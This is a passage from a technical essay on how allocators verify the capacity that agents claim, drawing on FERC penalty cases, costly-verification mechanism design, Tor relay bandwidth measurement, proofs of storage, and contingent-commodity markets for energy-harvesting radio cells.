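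If FERC could collect the full $26.5 million in penalties and the profits, anyone who thought the chance of being caught was above about 4 percent would have expected to lose money on the scheme. If it can collect only Mango's $1.5 million and the profits, the threshold is about 41 percent.

Voltus, another company that sold demand reductions to MISO, also registered customers without their knowledge and sold capacity that could not have performed. According to Certrec, a compliance firm, FERC ordered Voltus in January 2025 to return about $7.1 million and pay a penalty of about $10.9 million, and ordered Gregg Dixon to pay a separate $1 million. If the amount returned equals the company's gain, and Dixon's penalty is left out, the chance of being caught must exceed about 39 percent to make such conduct unprofitable on average. A company that expects to be caught one time in three could still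 profit, even if it pays in full each time.

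## Testing capacity and auditing claims

The companies were able to sell fictitious power reductions for years because nobody checked whether the contracts existed. An allocator that checks claims can make false ones unprofitable even if it can collect only moderate fines. But checks cost money, and when capacity is random, even a well-run test reveals little about what an agent can usually do.

### How often to check

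Suppose a false claim gains an agent g if the allocator doesn't check it and loses the agent B if the allocator does. If the allocator checks with probability q, the agent expects

(1 − q) × g − q × B

from the false claim. Lying therefore doesn't pay as long as

q ≥ g / (g + B).

Supplier A, which can make 100 units, gained 50 by claiming 125 when the buyer paid in advance. If the buyer can inspect A's factory and make it lose 450 for a false claim, it has to inspect one time in ten. The required rate rises as the loss shrinks:

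| A's loss when caught | Lowest inspection rate that deters A |
|---|---|
| 950 | 5% |
| 450 | 10% |
| 150 | 25% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the buyer can only cancel A's gain, so A risks nothing by lying and the buyer has to inspect every time. Agents with limited liability are near the bottom of the table, however large the official fine is.

The allocator also has to keep inspecting claims even when it no longer finds false ones. Suppose an inspection costs 10 and catching a false claim saves the allocator 100. Inspecting pays for itself only if more than one claim in ten is false. An allocator that decides each time whether to inspect will stop once false claims fall below that rate, and the false claims will return. It can avoid this by committing to inspections in advance, for example by hiring an outside auditor for a fixed number of them.

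Agents must not be able to predict inspections or fake what the inspector looks at. Auditing documents does little against firms that use shell companies to create capacity on paper, which Li and Qiu give as an example of costly exaggeration.

### Checking only claims that are worth the cost

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) ask how an allocator should use checks when it has one job to give out and can neither pay nor fine the agents. Every agent wants the job, and each privately knows its value, which is how much the allocator would gain by choosing it. The allocator can pay for a check that reveals an agent's value exactly, but can punish an agent only by refusing it the job.

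Suppose two agents each have a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a check costs 8. Under the best rule, the allocator names one of them in advance as the favoured agent. If the other agent reports less than 40, the favoured agent gets the job without a check. If the other agent reports more than 40, the allocator checks whichever agent reported the higher value and gives that agent the job if the report was true.

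The threshold is the report at which a check just pays for itself. The favoured agent is worth 50 on average. If the other agent is worth 40, the better of the two is worth 58 on average, which leaves 50 after the cost of the check. In general, the threshold t* solves

average of t = average of max(t, t*) − c,

where t is the favoured agent's value and c is the cost of a check. When the costs differ between agents, the allocator compares their values minus their checking costs.

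Under this rule, the allocator gains 60.8 on average. It would gain 58.7 if it always checked the higher report, 50 if it never checked, and 66.7 if it knew both values without having to check. Neither agent can gain by lying. The favoured agent's report doesn't matter unless the other agent reports more than 40, and in that case the allocator checks the winner.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is of this kind or a random choice between such rules. The allocator should favour agents with high average values, agents whose values vary little, and agents who are expensive to check. The last criterion gives agents a reason to make themselves hard to audit, for example by keeping poor records. If a check costs 8 for one supplier and 18 for an otherwise identical one, the second becomes the favoured agent.

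If the allocator can also fine liars, it can check less often. Suppose every agent values the job equally and the fine is worth three times as much as the job (g = 1 and B = 3 in the inspection condition). The allocator then has to check only a quarter of the winning claims it would otherwise have checked. The average checking cost per such claim falls from 8 to 2, so it becomes worthwhile to consider the other agent whenever that agent reports more than 20.

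The allocator has to know the distribution of values to calculate the threshold. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) offers a simpler rule for an allocator that wants to guard against the worst case: set the threshold at the mean of the agent's value.

### When the truth comes out after the assignment

An allocator may learn an agent's true value without spending resources on an audit, but only after giving that agent the job. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. In their model, if the winner lied, the allocator can destroy a fixed share of what the job is worth to that agent.

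Suppose this share is three quarters. If the job simply goes to the agent with the highest claim, everyone claims the maximum. An honest agent with a low value would almost never win, while a liar has the same chance as everyone else and keeps a quarter of the prize. To keep agents honest, the allocator has to make sure that

lowest chance of winning ≥ (1 − share destroyed) × highest chance of winning.

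With three agents whose values are again spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best rule is for the allocator to shortlist every agent that claims a value above 66.7 and add each of the others with a probability of about 7 percent. The allocator then draws the winner at random from the shortlist, or from all three agents if the shortlist is empty. A high-value agent wins two times in three, and a low-value agent wins one time in six. A low-value agent that lies also wins two times in three but keeps only a quarter of the prize, so it gains nothing by lying.

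With two agents, the allocator instead accepts only reports between about 44 and 78 and chooses the agent with the higher report, breaking ties at random. Agents with values outside this range report the nearest limit.

The allocator gains 65 on average with two agents and 66.7 with three, and inviting more doesn't increase this further. If it knew all the values, it would gain 91 on average with ten agents. But with more agents, each low-value agent has a smaller chance of winning, so the allocator also has to reduce the chances of the best agents to keep the low-value ones honest. A heavier penalty would help more than inviting more agents.

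### When the allocator can check only some claims

*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) considers an allocator with several identical jobs to assign and a fixed number of free checks, fewer than there are jobs. An inspection team that can visit only a few sites before the deadline is in this position. The best rule gives some jobs to the agents with the highest reports and assigns the rest by lottery.

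Their example has three agents, two jobs and one check, with values again scaled to run from 0 to 100. An agent that reports more than about 45 gets a job if its report is one of the two highest, while an agent that reports between 35 and 45 gets one only if its report is the highest. The allocator checks one of the agents that got jobs based on their reports, and assigns any leftover jobs to the remaining agents by lottery.

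An agent that claims a value of 100 is always selected but has a 65 percent chance of being checked. A liar therefore keeps the job 35 percent of the time. An honest agent with a low value has the same 35 percent chance of getting the job through the lottery.

With this rule, the allocator gains 122.3 on average from the two jobs, compared with 100 if it assigned them at random and 125 if it knew every value. A single check thus achieves almost 90 percent of the possible improvement. However, the rule works only if agents don't know what the others have reported. If an agent with a low value learned that both rivals had reported more than 45, it would know that no job was left for the lottery and would do better to lie. The favoured-agent rule works even if agents know each other's reports.

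### What changes when the allocator checks capacity

All three models concern an agent's value to the allocator, and a higher value is always better. For capacity, the allocator only needs to know whether the agent can do the work being assigned. Suppose a job consists of 50 units, each worth 1, and capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 100. An agent with a capacity of 90 is then no more useful than one with a capacity of 60, so the allocator has no reason to prefer the higher claim. The favoured-agent threshold stays at 40, because it depends only on how likely the favoured agent is to fall below it.

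An allocator can also respond to a doubtful claim by assigning less. If A claims 125 units and the buyer orders only 100, the buyer doesn't need to check the claim. The buyer can later order 110 and see how many arrive, although a failure could then leave it up to 10 units short.

A supplier may produce less than its capacity in a trial run, but it can't produce more unless it borrows equipment. The allocator can make borrowing harder by testing without notice, or by testing suppliers at the same time if it suspects they share machines.

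A test also takes up capacity that could have served someone. A factory can sell what it makes in a trial run, but a radio cell that transmits test data uses energy it needs to serve its users.

### One test shows one draw

When capacity is random, a test reveals one outcome, not the distribution the agent knows. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their rule still works if agents know only their expected value, but they assume that a check reveals everything the agent knows. If checks are slightly noisy, a rule close to theirs is still nearly optimal. If checks reveal nothing, the allocator should pick the agent with the highest expected value. They leave open the cases in between, which usually include a single test of a random capacity.

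Suppose an agent claims that its average capacity is 100. If it has overstated the average by 20 percent, the true figure is 83.3. The allocator runs n independent tests and accepts the claim if the average result is above 91.7, halfway between the two figures. If results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the number of tests it needs is

n = (2 × z × σ / 16.7)²,

where z is 1.645 if the allocator accepts a 5 percent chance of each kind of error and 2.326 if it accepts 1 percent. The two errors are rejecting an honest agent and accepting one that overstates by 20 percent.

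| Standard deviation of one test | Tests for 5% error rates | Tests for 1% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 27 | 29 | 57 |
| 50 | 98 | 195 |

The middle row uses a variation of 27 percent. *On the Accuracy of Tor Bandwidth Estimation* (Jansen and Johnson, 2021) found this much variation, on average, in the weekly capacity estimates of the volunteer computers that run the Tor network. With that much variation, a single test would reject 38 percent of honest agents and accept 38 percent of agents that overstate their capacity by 20 percent.

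Small exaggerations are much harder to detect. At 5 percent error rates, the allocator needs 348 tests instead of 29 to detect an agent that overstates its average by 5 percent. Stopping as soon as the results clearly show whether the agent is overstating roughly halves the average number of tests. But the tests have to be independent. Thirty tests of a wind farm on one stormy afternoon give little more information than one, and an allocator that cares about performance in rare emergencies may have to wait decades for 29 emergencies.

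But the allocator doesn't need certainty to deter lying. In the earlier example, an agent gains 50 from a false claim and loses 450 if the allocator rejects it. If an honest agent that fails the test also loses 450, an allocator that runs 29 tests per audit has to audit 11 percent of agents to make overstating by 20 percent unprofitable, an average of about 3.2 tests per agent. With one test per audit, it has to audit 36 percent of agents but runs an average of only 0.36 tests per agent.

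The saving comes at the expense of honest agents. Their expected loss from mistaken fines rises from 2.5 to 61, which is more than a liar would gain if undetected. An allocator that uses quick, unreliable tests may therefore drive honest agents away. It could retest after a bad first result instead of fining the agent, but then it would need more tests.

### How Tor measures its relays

Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom on the internet. Volunteers run its relays, and a user's traffic normally passes through three of them. The user's software picks relays at random, with probabilities roughly proportional to their estimated bandwidth, the amount of traffic they can carry per second. Volunteers aren't paid for carrying traffic, but a relay that carries more can observe more, which helps an attacker identify users. Johnson, Jansen and colleagues (2017) point out in *PeerFlow*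 that the network therefore can't trust volunteers to report their own bandwidth.

Tor can't fine anonymous volunteers either. A relay caught overstating its capacity loses little more than its place in the network, so B is close to zero and Tor would have to check nearly every relay to meet the inspection condition.

Tor once relied on the relays' own reports. It then added a measurement system called TorFlow, which downloaded files through each relay and compared the speeds. TorFlow didn't replace the reports but multiplied them:

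weight = reported bandwidth × (measured speed / average measured speed).

A relay that reports 100 megabits per second and is 20 percent faster than average gets a weight of 120. If it reports 1,000 instead, its weight rises to 1,200. Relays could also treat test traffic better than ordinary traffic. *FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020) cites demonstrations in which researchers inflated a relay's weight by factors of 89 and 177.

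Honest relays, by contrast, understated their capacity. A relay reports the highest speed it has sustained for ten seconds in the past five days, so one with few users reports less than it could carry. Jansen and Johnson sent extra traffic through 4,867 relays for 20 seconds each, and the network's total reported capacity rose by about 200 gigabits per second, or roughly 50 percent. An allocator that checked only for exaggeration would have missed this unused capacity.

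FlashFlow, the system that Traudt and colleagues propose, requires relays to demonstrate their capacity. Several computers together send a relay as much random data as it can handle for 30 seconds. The relay has to decrypt the data and send it back, and the computers check a sample of what returns. The capacity estimate is the median of the 30 one-second totals. Several authorities measure each relay at secret, random times, and the network uses the median of their results. A relay that offers its full capacity less than half the time will therefore probably get a low score.

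To avoid cutting off users during the test, FlashFlow lets ordinary traffic make up as much as a quarter of the total, but it has to rely on the relay to report how much ordinary traffic it carried. A relay that can carry 100 megabits per second could use all of it for the test and falsely report another 33 of ordinary traffic, for a score of 133, or 1.33 times its true capacity. The designers could lower this limit to 1.11 times by allowing only a tenth, but more users would lose speed during tests.

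In experiments with relays of known capacity, FlashFlow's estimates were within 11 percent of the truth 95 percent of the time. If errors of this size are random, two tests are enough to distinguish an honest relay from one whose true capacity is a sixth below its claim. But a relay can overstate its capacity by 20 percent in every test by exaggerating its ordinary traffic, so repeating the test doesn't help.

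Traudt and colleagues compare FlashFlow with TorFlow and with two systems in which relays measure one another. The figures for the latter two systems are based on the assumption that a fifth of the network's relays can be trusted.

| System | Extra bandwidth for measuring | Largest demonstrated inflation | Time to measure the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorFlow | 1 gigabit per second | 177 times | 2 days |
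| EigenSpeed | None | 21.5 times | 1 day |
| PeerFlow | None | 10 times | 14 days or more |
| FlashFlow | 3 gigabits per second | 1.33 times | 5 hours |

In a simulated network, FlashFlow also reduced the share of traffic weight assigned to the wrong relays from 29 to 4 percent and cut the median time to download a 1-megabyte file by 29 percent. But a short test may capture a burst of speed that the relay can't sustain, and relays that share a machine may each get credit for all of its capacity. FlashFlow also doesn't verify that a relay carries users' traffic when nobody is testing it.

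Tor has not switched to FlashFlow. The design document by Traudt, Johnson and colleagues (2020) is still marked as a draft in Tor's specifications. The network uses sbws, a newer scanner that Jansen and Johnson describe as similar to TorFlow in design and limitations. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) reports that Tor still combines its measurements with figures that relays report about themselves.

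The measurements themselves remain imprecise. 1AEO's *View Relay "TORKeFFORG32"* (2026), a statistics page for one relay, shows that five of Tor's seven measuring authorities had scored the relay as of 5 November 2026. Their results differed by a factor of more than two, from 256 to 576 megabits per second, with a median of 440. The relay itself reported 276, but the gap between that figure and the median doesn't show that it understated its capacity, because the scores serve to compare relays with one another.

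*ParTEETor* (2024) describes an approach in which relays go back to reporting their own bandwidth, but a protected part of the processor certifies the figure. The operator can't alter the report without creating a mismatch. This works only for relays that have such hardware.

### Proofs of storage

Disk space is much easier to verify. Some storage networks, such as Filecoin, pay members to store data and require regular cryptographic proof that they are storing it. In a simple version, the allocator has the agent fill the claimed space with incompressible data and keeps only a short digital fingerprint of it. The allocator then requests random blocks and uses the fingerprint to verify them.

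Suppose an agent claims 120 terabytes but has only 100. It can store five sixths of the data, so it can answer each question with a probability of 5/6. The chance that it answers 17 questions in a row is

(5/6)¹⁷ ≈ 4.5 percent.

An honest agent with a working disk can answer every question, so the allocator can reject any agent that misses a question without risk of rejecting an honest one. If an agent overstates its capacity by 20 percent, seventeen questions catch it more than 95 percent of the time. In the earlier example of random capacity, the allocator needed 29 tests and still rejected one honest agent in twenty.

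The proof fails if the agent can recreate missing blocks on demand, so generating a block has to take longer than the deadline for answering. Each account also has to store different data, or several accounts could use the same disk. This solves FlashFlow's problem with shared machines, because a full disk can't hold a second agent's data.

Bandwidth leaves no such lasting evidence. A relay that returns random data at full speed proves that it has the bandwidth at that moment, but an hour later it may be sharing its connection with other programs. Stored data can also disappear after a proof, which is why storage networks repeat their tests and take deposits. But a storage provider has to keep its disk full between tests, whereas a relay has to keep its bandwidth free only while somebody is measuring it.

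An agent can't prove capacity that doesn't exist yet. A small cell with a solar panel could prove that its battery now holds enough energy for five users, but not how much sunlight will reach the panel tomorrow. The allocator can estimate a distribution of the cell's capacity without relying on the cell's report, by inspecting the panel and combining its size with weather records. PJM similarly uses past data to limit how much capacity a power plant can sell. The cell may still have information that the allocator lacks, for example that a new building now shades its panel every afternoon.

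## Letting agents buy tasks before they know their capacity

The allocator can put a price on users and let each small cell decide how many to take, instead of asking the cell for its capacity. A cell that overestimates its capacity then pays for users it can't serve.

Maghsudi and Hossain design a market of this kind for their energy-harvesting cells. The cells are the consumers, and each user is a good with only one unit available. Two cells can share a user by each serving that user part of the time, so the goods can be divisible. A macro base station, a large mast that covers the whole area, can run the market.

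The cells trade while they are still harvesting energy. A state lists how much energy each cell ends up with. Each cell knows the average quality of its own links to the users but not of the other cells' links. After the harvest, it serves the users it has bought as far as it can, and pays for them.

A cell has to pay for every user it buys, including those it lacks the energy to serve, so buying too many can leave it with a loss. According to Maghsudi and Hossain, this stops cells from overestimating their energy and "guides the system towards optimality and truthfulness". However, they prove no theorem about honest reporting. They do not use the VCG payment, which rewards honesty, because it may not lead to an equilibrium in such a market.

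### What a cell buys at a given price

Suppose a cell will have enough energy for either 2 users or 6, with equal probability, and earns 1 for each user it serves. It is sure to serve the first two users it buys. It serves each of the next four only half the time, so they are worth 0.5 each.

| Users bought | Average number served | Profit at a price of 0.4 | Profit at a price of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
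| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The cell buys 6 users at a price of 0.4 and 2 at a price of 0.6, as the earlier formula for the best report predicts. It would claim an eighth user if users were free, but it doesn't buy one at either price.

The price limits how much capacity the cell claims, but it doesn't make the cell report its capacity truthfully. The cell can serve 4 users on average, yet it doesn't buy 4 at either price. If it buys 6 at a price of 0.4, the allocator learns only that the cell estimates at least a 40 percent chance of serving a sixth user. A cell certain of serving six would make the same purchase, and so would one that was wrong about its panel.

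The allocator can learn more by quoting a series of prices. The price at which a cell gives up its sixth user equals the probability it assigns to being able to serve six. A cell that answered honestly at every price would reveal its whole probability distribution over capacity.

### How the market finds the price

Maghsudi and Hossain use tatonnement, a procedure in which an auctioneer announces prices, the cells say what they would buy, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices before anyone trades. For divisible users, the rule is

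new price = old price + α × (demand − supply),

where α is a small positive number. Suppose there are eight identical users, so that a single price is enough. Cell X is the one in the table above, and cell Y can always serve 6 users. If the price starts at 0.2 and α is 0.05, the procedure takes three rounds:

| Round | Price | X wants | Y wants | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
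| 2 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The cells now trade at 0.6, and together they can serve all eight users every night. If they had traded at 0.4, with X taking six users and Y taking two, they would have served six users on average.

With a step size α of 0.25, the price would jump from 0.2 to 1.2 in the first round, and nobody would buy. For indivisible users, the auctioneer adds α to the price of every user that more than one cell wants and never lowers a price, so it can't undo such a jump. *Distributed Channel Assignment in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Mochaourab, Holfeld and Wirth, 2014) studies the same procedure for radio channels in a market without uncertainty. In its simulations, larger steps ended the auction sooner but led to much worse assignments.

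The procedure doesn't need a central auctioneer, because the cells can broadcast their demands and each update the prices by the same rule. But it relies on the cells reporting their demands truthfully, and a cell large enough to move a price may have an incentive to misstate its demand.

### Buying users for some states only

So far, a cell has kept the same users whatever it harvests. In the full model, cells trade contingent commodities, so the assignment can vary with the state. Safra's *Contingent Commodities* explains this idea of Arrow and Debreu, in which a good's description also specifies the event in which the good becomes available. "User 4 on a sunny day" and "user 4 on a windy day" are then two goods with separate prices. An Arrow-Debreu equilibrium is a set of prices for these goods at which every cell buys what it likes best within its budget and supply equals demand.

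Suppose a solar-powered cell can serve six users on a sunny day and two on a windy day, and a wind-powered cell the reverse. Sunny and windy days are equally likely, and there are eight identical users. If each cell keeps four users in all weather, one cell always has enough energy for only two of its users, so together the cells serve six.

With contingent goods, the solar cell can give the wind cell two of its windy-day users in return for two sunny-day users. If both goods have the same price, each cell can afford exactly this swap. The cells then serve all eight users whether it is sunny or windy.

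The number of goods grows quickly because each state specifies the energy level of every cell. Ten cells with five possible energy levels each have about 9.8 million joint states, and the market needs a separate good for every user in each state. Maghsudi and Hossain acknowledge that the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of contingent goods.

### Prices that are fixed or vary with the state

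Maghsudi and Hossain write that "prices are not state contingent, whereas allocations are", but their formulas give each user a separate price in every state. Arrow-Debreu theory could reconcile the two, because a buyer there pays in advance for all its contingent goods, at a different price for each, so its total payment doesn't depend on which state occurs. But in Maghsudi and Hossain's procedure, a cell pays only for the contracts that take effect.

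These details determine whether their argument against overstating works. The table shows what cell X, which can serve 2 or 6 users, would buy under three sets of terms.

| Terms | What X buys | Users it cannot serve |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase for all states | 6 at a price of 0.4, 2 at a price of 0.6 | 4 on bad nights, if the price is 0.4 |
| A purchase for each state, paid for only if the state occurs | 6 for good nights and 2 for bad ones, at any price below 1 | None |
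| A purchase for each state, paid for in advance | 6 for good nights and 2 for bad ones, at any price below 0.5 | None |

Having to pay for users it can't serve discourages the cell from overbuying only if it makes one purchase for all states. If it buys separately for each state, it has no reason to buy users it can't serve in that state, so the payment has no effect. The market then relies on the contract for the actual state taking effect.

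A single price can't clear the market if purchases vary with the state. Suppose there are eight users and two cells that share the same weather, and each cell can serve 6 users on good nights and 2 on bad ones. At any price below 1, the cells together demand 12 users on good nights and only 4 on bad ones. To clear the market, the price has to rise to 1 on good nights and fall to zero on bad ones.

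### Who says which state has occurred

A cell's energy is part of the state, and the cell may be the only one that can measure it. If the others can't check its measurement, the market again depends on an honest report, this time one made after the harvest.

Suppose X has bought 6 users for good nights at 0.9 each and 2 for bad nights at 0.3 each, and pays only for the contract that takes effect. On a good night, it earns 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 if it is honest, but 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 if it says the night is bad. It therefore understates its energy, and four users it could have served lose their place. Prices are likely to be higher for good nights, as in this example, because users are scarce when the cells have plenty of energy.

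If X pays in advance, its report no longer affects what it pays. On a bad night, it can report a good one, receive six users and serve two, the same number it would have served if it had been honest. A slight benefit from having more users would be enough to make it overstate, and four users would then go without service even if another cell had energy to spare.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, notes that people seem to make fewer contingent deals than the theory suggests, and considers contracts where verifying the state is costly. A meter that the cell's owner can't tamper with would solve the problem here, but the network would have to install one in every cell.

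A simpler solution is to base the contracts on something everyone can observe, such as a public weather station's reading. This also reduces millions of states to a handful, but some private uncertainty remains. Suppose the solar cell can serve 6 users on 80 percent of sunny days and only 2 on the rest. Its third to sixth users are worth an average of 0.8 each on a sunny day. At a sunny-day price of 0.7 it buys six, and on one sunny day in five it pays for four users that it can't serve. The contract accounts for the weather through the public reading, and having to pay for users it can't serve discourages the cell from overstating what its own equipment can do.

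### Whether unspent budget is worth anything

At a price of 0.6, X bought only two users because it preferred to keep its money. In Maghsudi and Hossain's market, the cells have no money of their own. The macro station gives each cell an endowment of users, and the cell's budget is what those users are worth at current prices. Yet one of the paper's formulas subtracts the price of the users from the cell's data rate, as if the cell could keep what it doesn't spend.

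If unspent budget is worthless, X's claim in the example is limited only by its endowment, and the price has no effect. With an endowment of four users, X has a budget of 1.6 at a price of 0.4 and 2.4 at a price of 0.6, and either budget buys exactly four users. With an endowment of ten, X could keep all ten even though it can never serve more than six, because it would gain nothing by selling any. If the users differed, X would trade for those with the best links, but it would still have no reason to leave any budget unspent.

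Maghsudi and Hossain suggest giving larger endowments to cells that are likely to harvest more energy, based for example on weather history or forecasts. This is safe if the station uses public records, but cells can exploit it if they supply the forecasts themselves. Suppose the station divides the eight users between X and Y in proportion to their forecasts. Honest forecasts would give each cell four users, but X exaggerates and gets six.

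If the cells trade for real money at 0.6, X gains 1.2 at Y's expense. The final assignment stays the same, because X still prefers to serve two users and sells the other four. If the budget is worthless outside the market, X keeps all six. X then serves 4 users on average instead of 3, but Y serves 2 instead of 4, so the total falls from 7 to 6. X can still gain by overstating the forecast that determines its budget, although it no longer gains by overstating its demand.

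### What the theorems assume

Maghsudi and Hossain use established theorems to show that their market has an equilibrium and that tatonnement reaches it. Most of these theorems require users to be gross substitutes, which means that if some users become more expensive, a cell still wants the others it wanted before.

| Result | Divisible users | Indivisible users |
|---|---|---|
| An equilibrium exists | Payoffs are continuous, increasing and concave, and each cell starts with a share of every user | Extra users never lower a payoff, and users are gross substitutes |
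| It is Pareto optimal | Payoffs are increasing | Extra users never lower a payoff |
| It is unique | Users are gross substitutes | Not claimed |
| Tatonnement converges | Users are gross substitutes and steps are small; prices approach equilibrium over time | Users are gross substitutes and prices start near zero; finite number of rounds |

To meet these conditions, Maghsudi and Hossain simplify the cells' payoffs. In their model, a cell can broadcast to all its users at full power, divide its power equally among them, or give each user a fixed amount of power. A cell can run out of energy before serving everyone only in the last case. They leave this limit out of the simplified payoff and assume that the cell will serve every user it buys.

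Under this assumption, X would value every user at 1 and want all eight at a price of 0.6. It would serve four on average and lose 0.8. Paying for unserved users can't restrain a cell that leaves them out of its calculation. The simplification may also be unnecessary, at least when the cells buy separately for each state. Mochaourab and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists even if each radio can use only a limited number of channels, and a cell's energy limit in a given state has the same form.

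Their existence proof for indivisible goods assumes that every buyer has ample money and values any money left over. Maghsudi and Hossain cite the same underlying theorem, but it doesn't cover cells whose budgets come only from their endowments.

Pareto optimality is also weaker than Maghsudi and Hossain's stated goal of maximising the total expected data rate. It means only that no cell can gain without another losing. In one of their examples, cell 1 would get a data rate of 0.67 from the first user and 0.13 from the second, while cell 2 would get 1.62 and 6.01. Cell 1 starts with half of the first user and 0.3 of the second, and cell 2 owns the rest. In the equilibrium they report, cell 1 has 0.67 of the first user and cell 2 has everything else. The total data rate is about 6.99, compared with 7.63 if cell 2 served both users.

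The same example casts doubt on whether the equilibrium is unique. To reach the reported outcome, cell 1 trades its 0.3 of the second user for 0.17 of the first, so the first user costs about 1.76 times as much as the second. But the market also clears if both users cost the same. Cell 1 then gets 0.3 of the first user and ends up with 0.8 of it, while cell 2 has all of the second user and can't buy any more. The uniqueness theorem needs the stronger condition that demand for the other goods strictly rises whenever one price goes up, but demand here doesn't always respond.

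Convergence is doubtful for divisible users too, because the cells' payoffs are linear. *Balancing the Robustness and Convergence of Tatonnement* (Cole and Tao, 2019) gives an example with two goods and one buyer that values them equally. If the prices are 1.1 and 0.9, the buyer spends all its money on the cheaper good. That good's price then rises and the other's falls, and with the example's step size the two prices swap every round.

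This example is a Fisher market, where buyers have fixed amounts of money. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (Nan, Gao and Kroer, 2024) proves that in such markets, with small enough steps, prices quickly get close to equilibrium and stay close, and that smaller steps bring them closer. *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (2023) warns that the usual convergence rates for gross substitutes don't apply to linear payoffs. In practice, the station would have to stop when demand nearly equals supply and divide any disputed users itself.

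### The simulated network

Maghsudi and Hossain simulate a network with ten users, four cells and four states, which makes 40 contingent goods. Each state is a combination of the cells' energy levels. In one state, for example, the cells have 6, 2, 1 and 5 units of energy. If the simulation included every combination of the cells' possible levels, there would be 72 states and 720 goods.

Each cell uses its own randomly chosen probabilities. The state just mentioned has a 50 percent chance in cell 1 and a 15 percent chance in cell 3. The endowments are random too.

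Maghsudi and Hossain compare the market with four other methods: assigning each user to the cell with the strongest average link, assigning each user to the nearest cell, choosing the matching with the highest total link quality, and assigning users at random. They show this comparison for two of the four states, with fixed power for each user. They conclude that the market performs well, and best with fixed power, apart from occasional small inefficiencies. They attribute these to the random endowments and inaccurate probabilities, and expect much better results if endowments reflect past harvests.

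No cell in the simulation misreports anything. Each one calculates its demand from its actual data rates and the probabilities it was given, and the correct contract takes effect after the harvest. The simulation therefore shows how the market works when cells are honest, but it doesn't test the claim about overstating. A direct test would let one cell inflate its forecast or lie about its harvest, then compare its payoff with what it would have earned by reporting honestly.

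### Machines that share tasks

*Distributed Task Management in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Maghsudi and van der Schaar, 2018) extends the market to machines that exchange several types of task. Tasks arrive at each machine at random. The state of the world, such as the weather, affects how many arrive and how well each machine can do them. Before the state is known, the machines agree on who will do what share of each task in every possible state, and only the agreement for the actual state takes effect.

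A machine that does an amount x of a task has a payoff of

ρ × (1 − e^(−x/ρ)),

where ρ measures how well it does that task. If ρ is 1, the first unit brings 0.63 and the second 0.23. Additional work always brings something, however much the machine already has. The model therefore has no limit on how much work a machine can do, and a shortfall can't occur.

The machines are also averse to risk, so Maghsudi and van der Schaar replace each random amount of work with the certain amount that the machine would value equally. For example, a machine with a risk-aversion parameter ρ of 1 values an equal chance of 0 or 2 units the same as a certain 0.57 units, although the average is 1. Each machine's budget is the value of the tasks that arrive at it, and tatonnement sets the prices.

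In a small example, one radio station has many solar cells and another has fewer solar cells but some wind turbines. Both relay signals and do computations for nearby devices. The first station does most of the computing on sunny days and the second does most on windy days. The first does most of the relaying in both kinds of weather because it is more likely to have a free channel.

### Agreements that machines have no reason to leave

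Maghsudi and van der Schaar look for agreements in the strong sequential core because they want agreements that hold without an authority to enforce them. Under such an agreement, before the state is known, no group of machines could make all its members better off on average by sharing only its own tasks. Once the state is known, no group could gain by taking its tasks back and sharing them among its members.

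This works for swaps within one state. Suppose that on sunny days one machine is good at relaying and another at computing. They can swap sunny-day tasks so that both gain, and neither would benefit from withdrawing once the day turns out sunny.

Letting machines buy tasks in advance can fail when they have reason to insure each other. Suppose there is one type of task and two machines with a ρ of 4. On a sunny day, 6 units arrive at the first machine and 2 at the second, and on a windy day the numbers are reversed. Sunny and windy days are equally likely.

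| Agreement | Payoff after receiving 6 units | Payoff after receiving 2 units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine keeps its own tasks | 3.11 | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Each machine does 4 units | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

Both machines prefer in advance to share equally. But on a sunny day, the first machine would rather keep its 6 units than give 2 away. The only agreement neither machine would leave afterwards is for each to keep its own tasks, which both would have rejected in advance. The strong sequential core is therefore empty in this example.

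This conflicts with the theorem that the market's equilibrium is always in the strong sequential core. If each machine has a separate budget for every state, as in Maghsudi and van der Schaar's optimisation problem, the machines can't trade across states and each keeps its own tasks. If one budget covers both states, they trade until each does 4 units. The proof uses a single budget to rule out objections in advance and separate budgets to rule them out afterwards, but no agreement in the example satisfies both.

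The paper's abstract goes further and says the core and the equilibrium are equivalent. Equivalence would also require every agreement in the core to be a market equilibrium, which is not part of the theorem.

Even where the theorem holds, "self-enforcing" means only that no group gains by withdrawing its tasks and working separately. A machine can still accept tasks and leave them undone, or lie about its performance or the state. Maghsudi and van der Schaar don't treat demand as private information, so they also assume away false statements of demand.

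They also simulate four machines with three types of task and three states. Tatonnement brings excess demand below 0.01 within 60 rounds. The expected total payoff is higher than when the machines divide the tasks equally or at random, or when each task goes to a single machine chosen to maximise total performance. They find no group that would gain by leaving, before or after the state is known. But each machine's workload has the same distribution in every state, so the simulation leaves out the conflict in the example above. No machine misreports in this simulation either.

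### More recent task markets

*Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) uses a pseudomarket, in which workers buy tasks with an artificial currency. The mechanism calculates each worker's budget together with the prices, so that workloads balance and the market clears. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists and is efficient given what the workers know when they trade.

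An allocator that sets budgets this way doesn't need to base them on forecasts of capacity, which removes one reason to exaggerate. But if the currency has no use outside the market, workers have no reason to leave any unspent, so the price alone won't stop them from taking on more than they can do.

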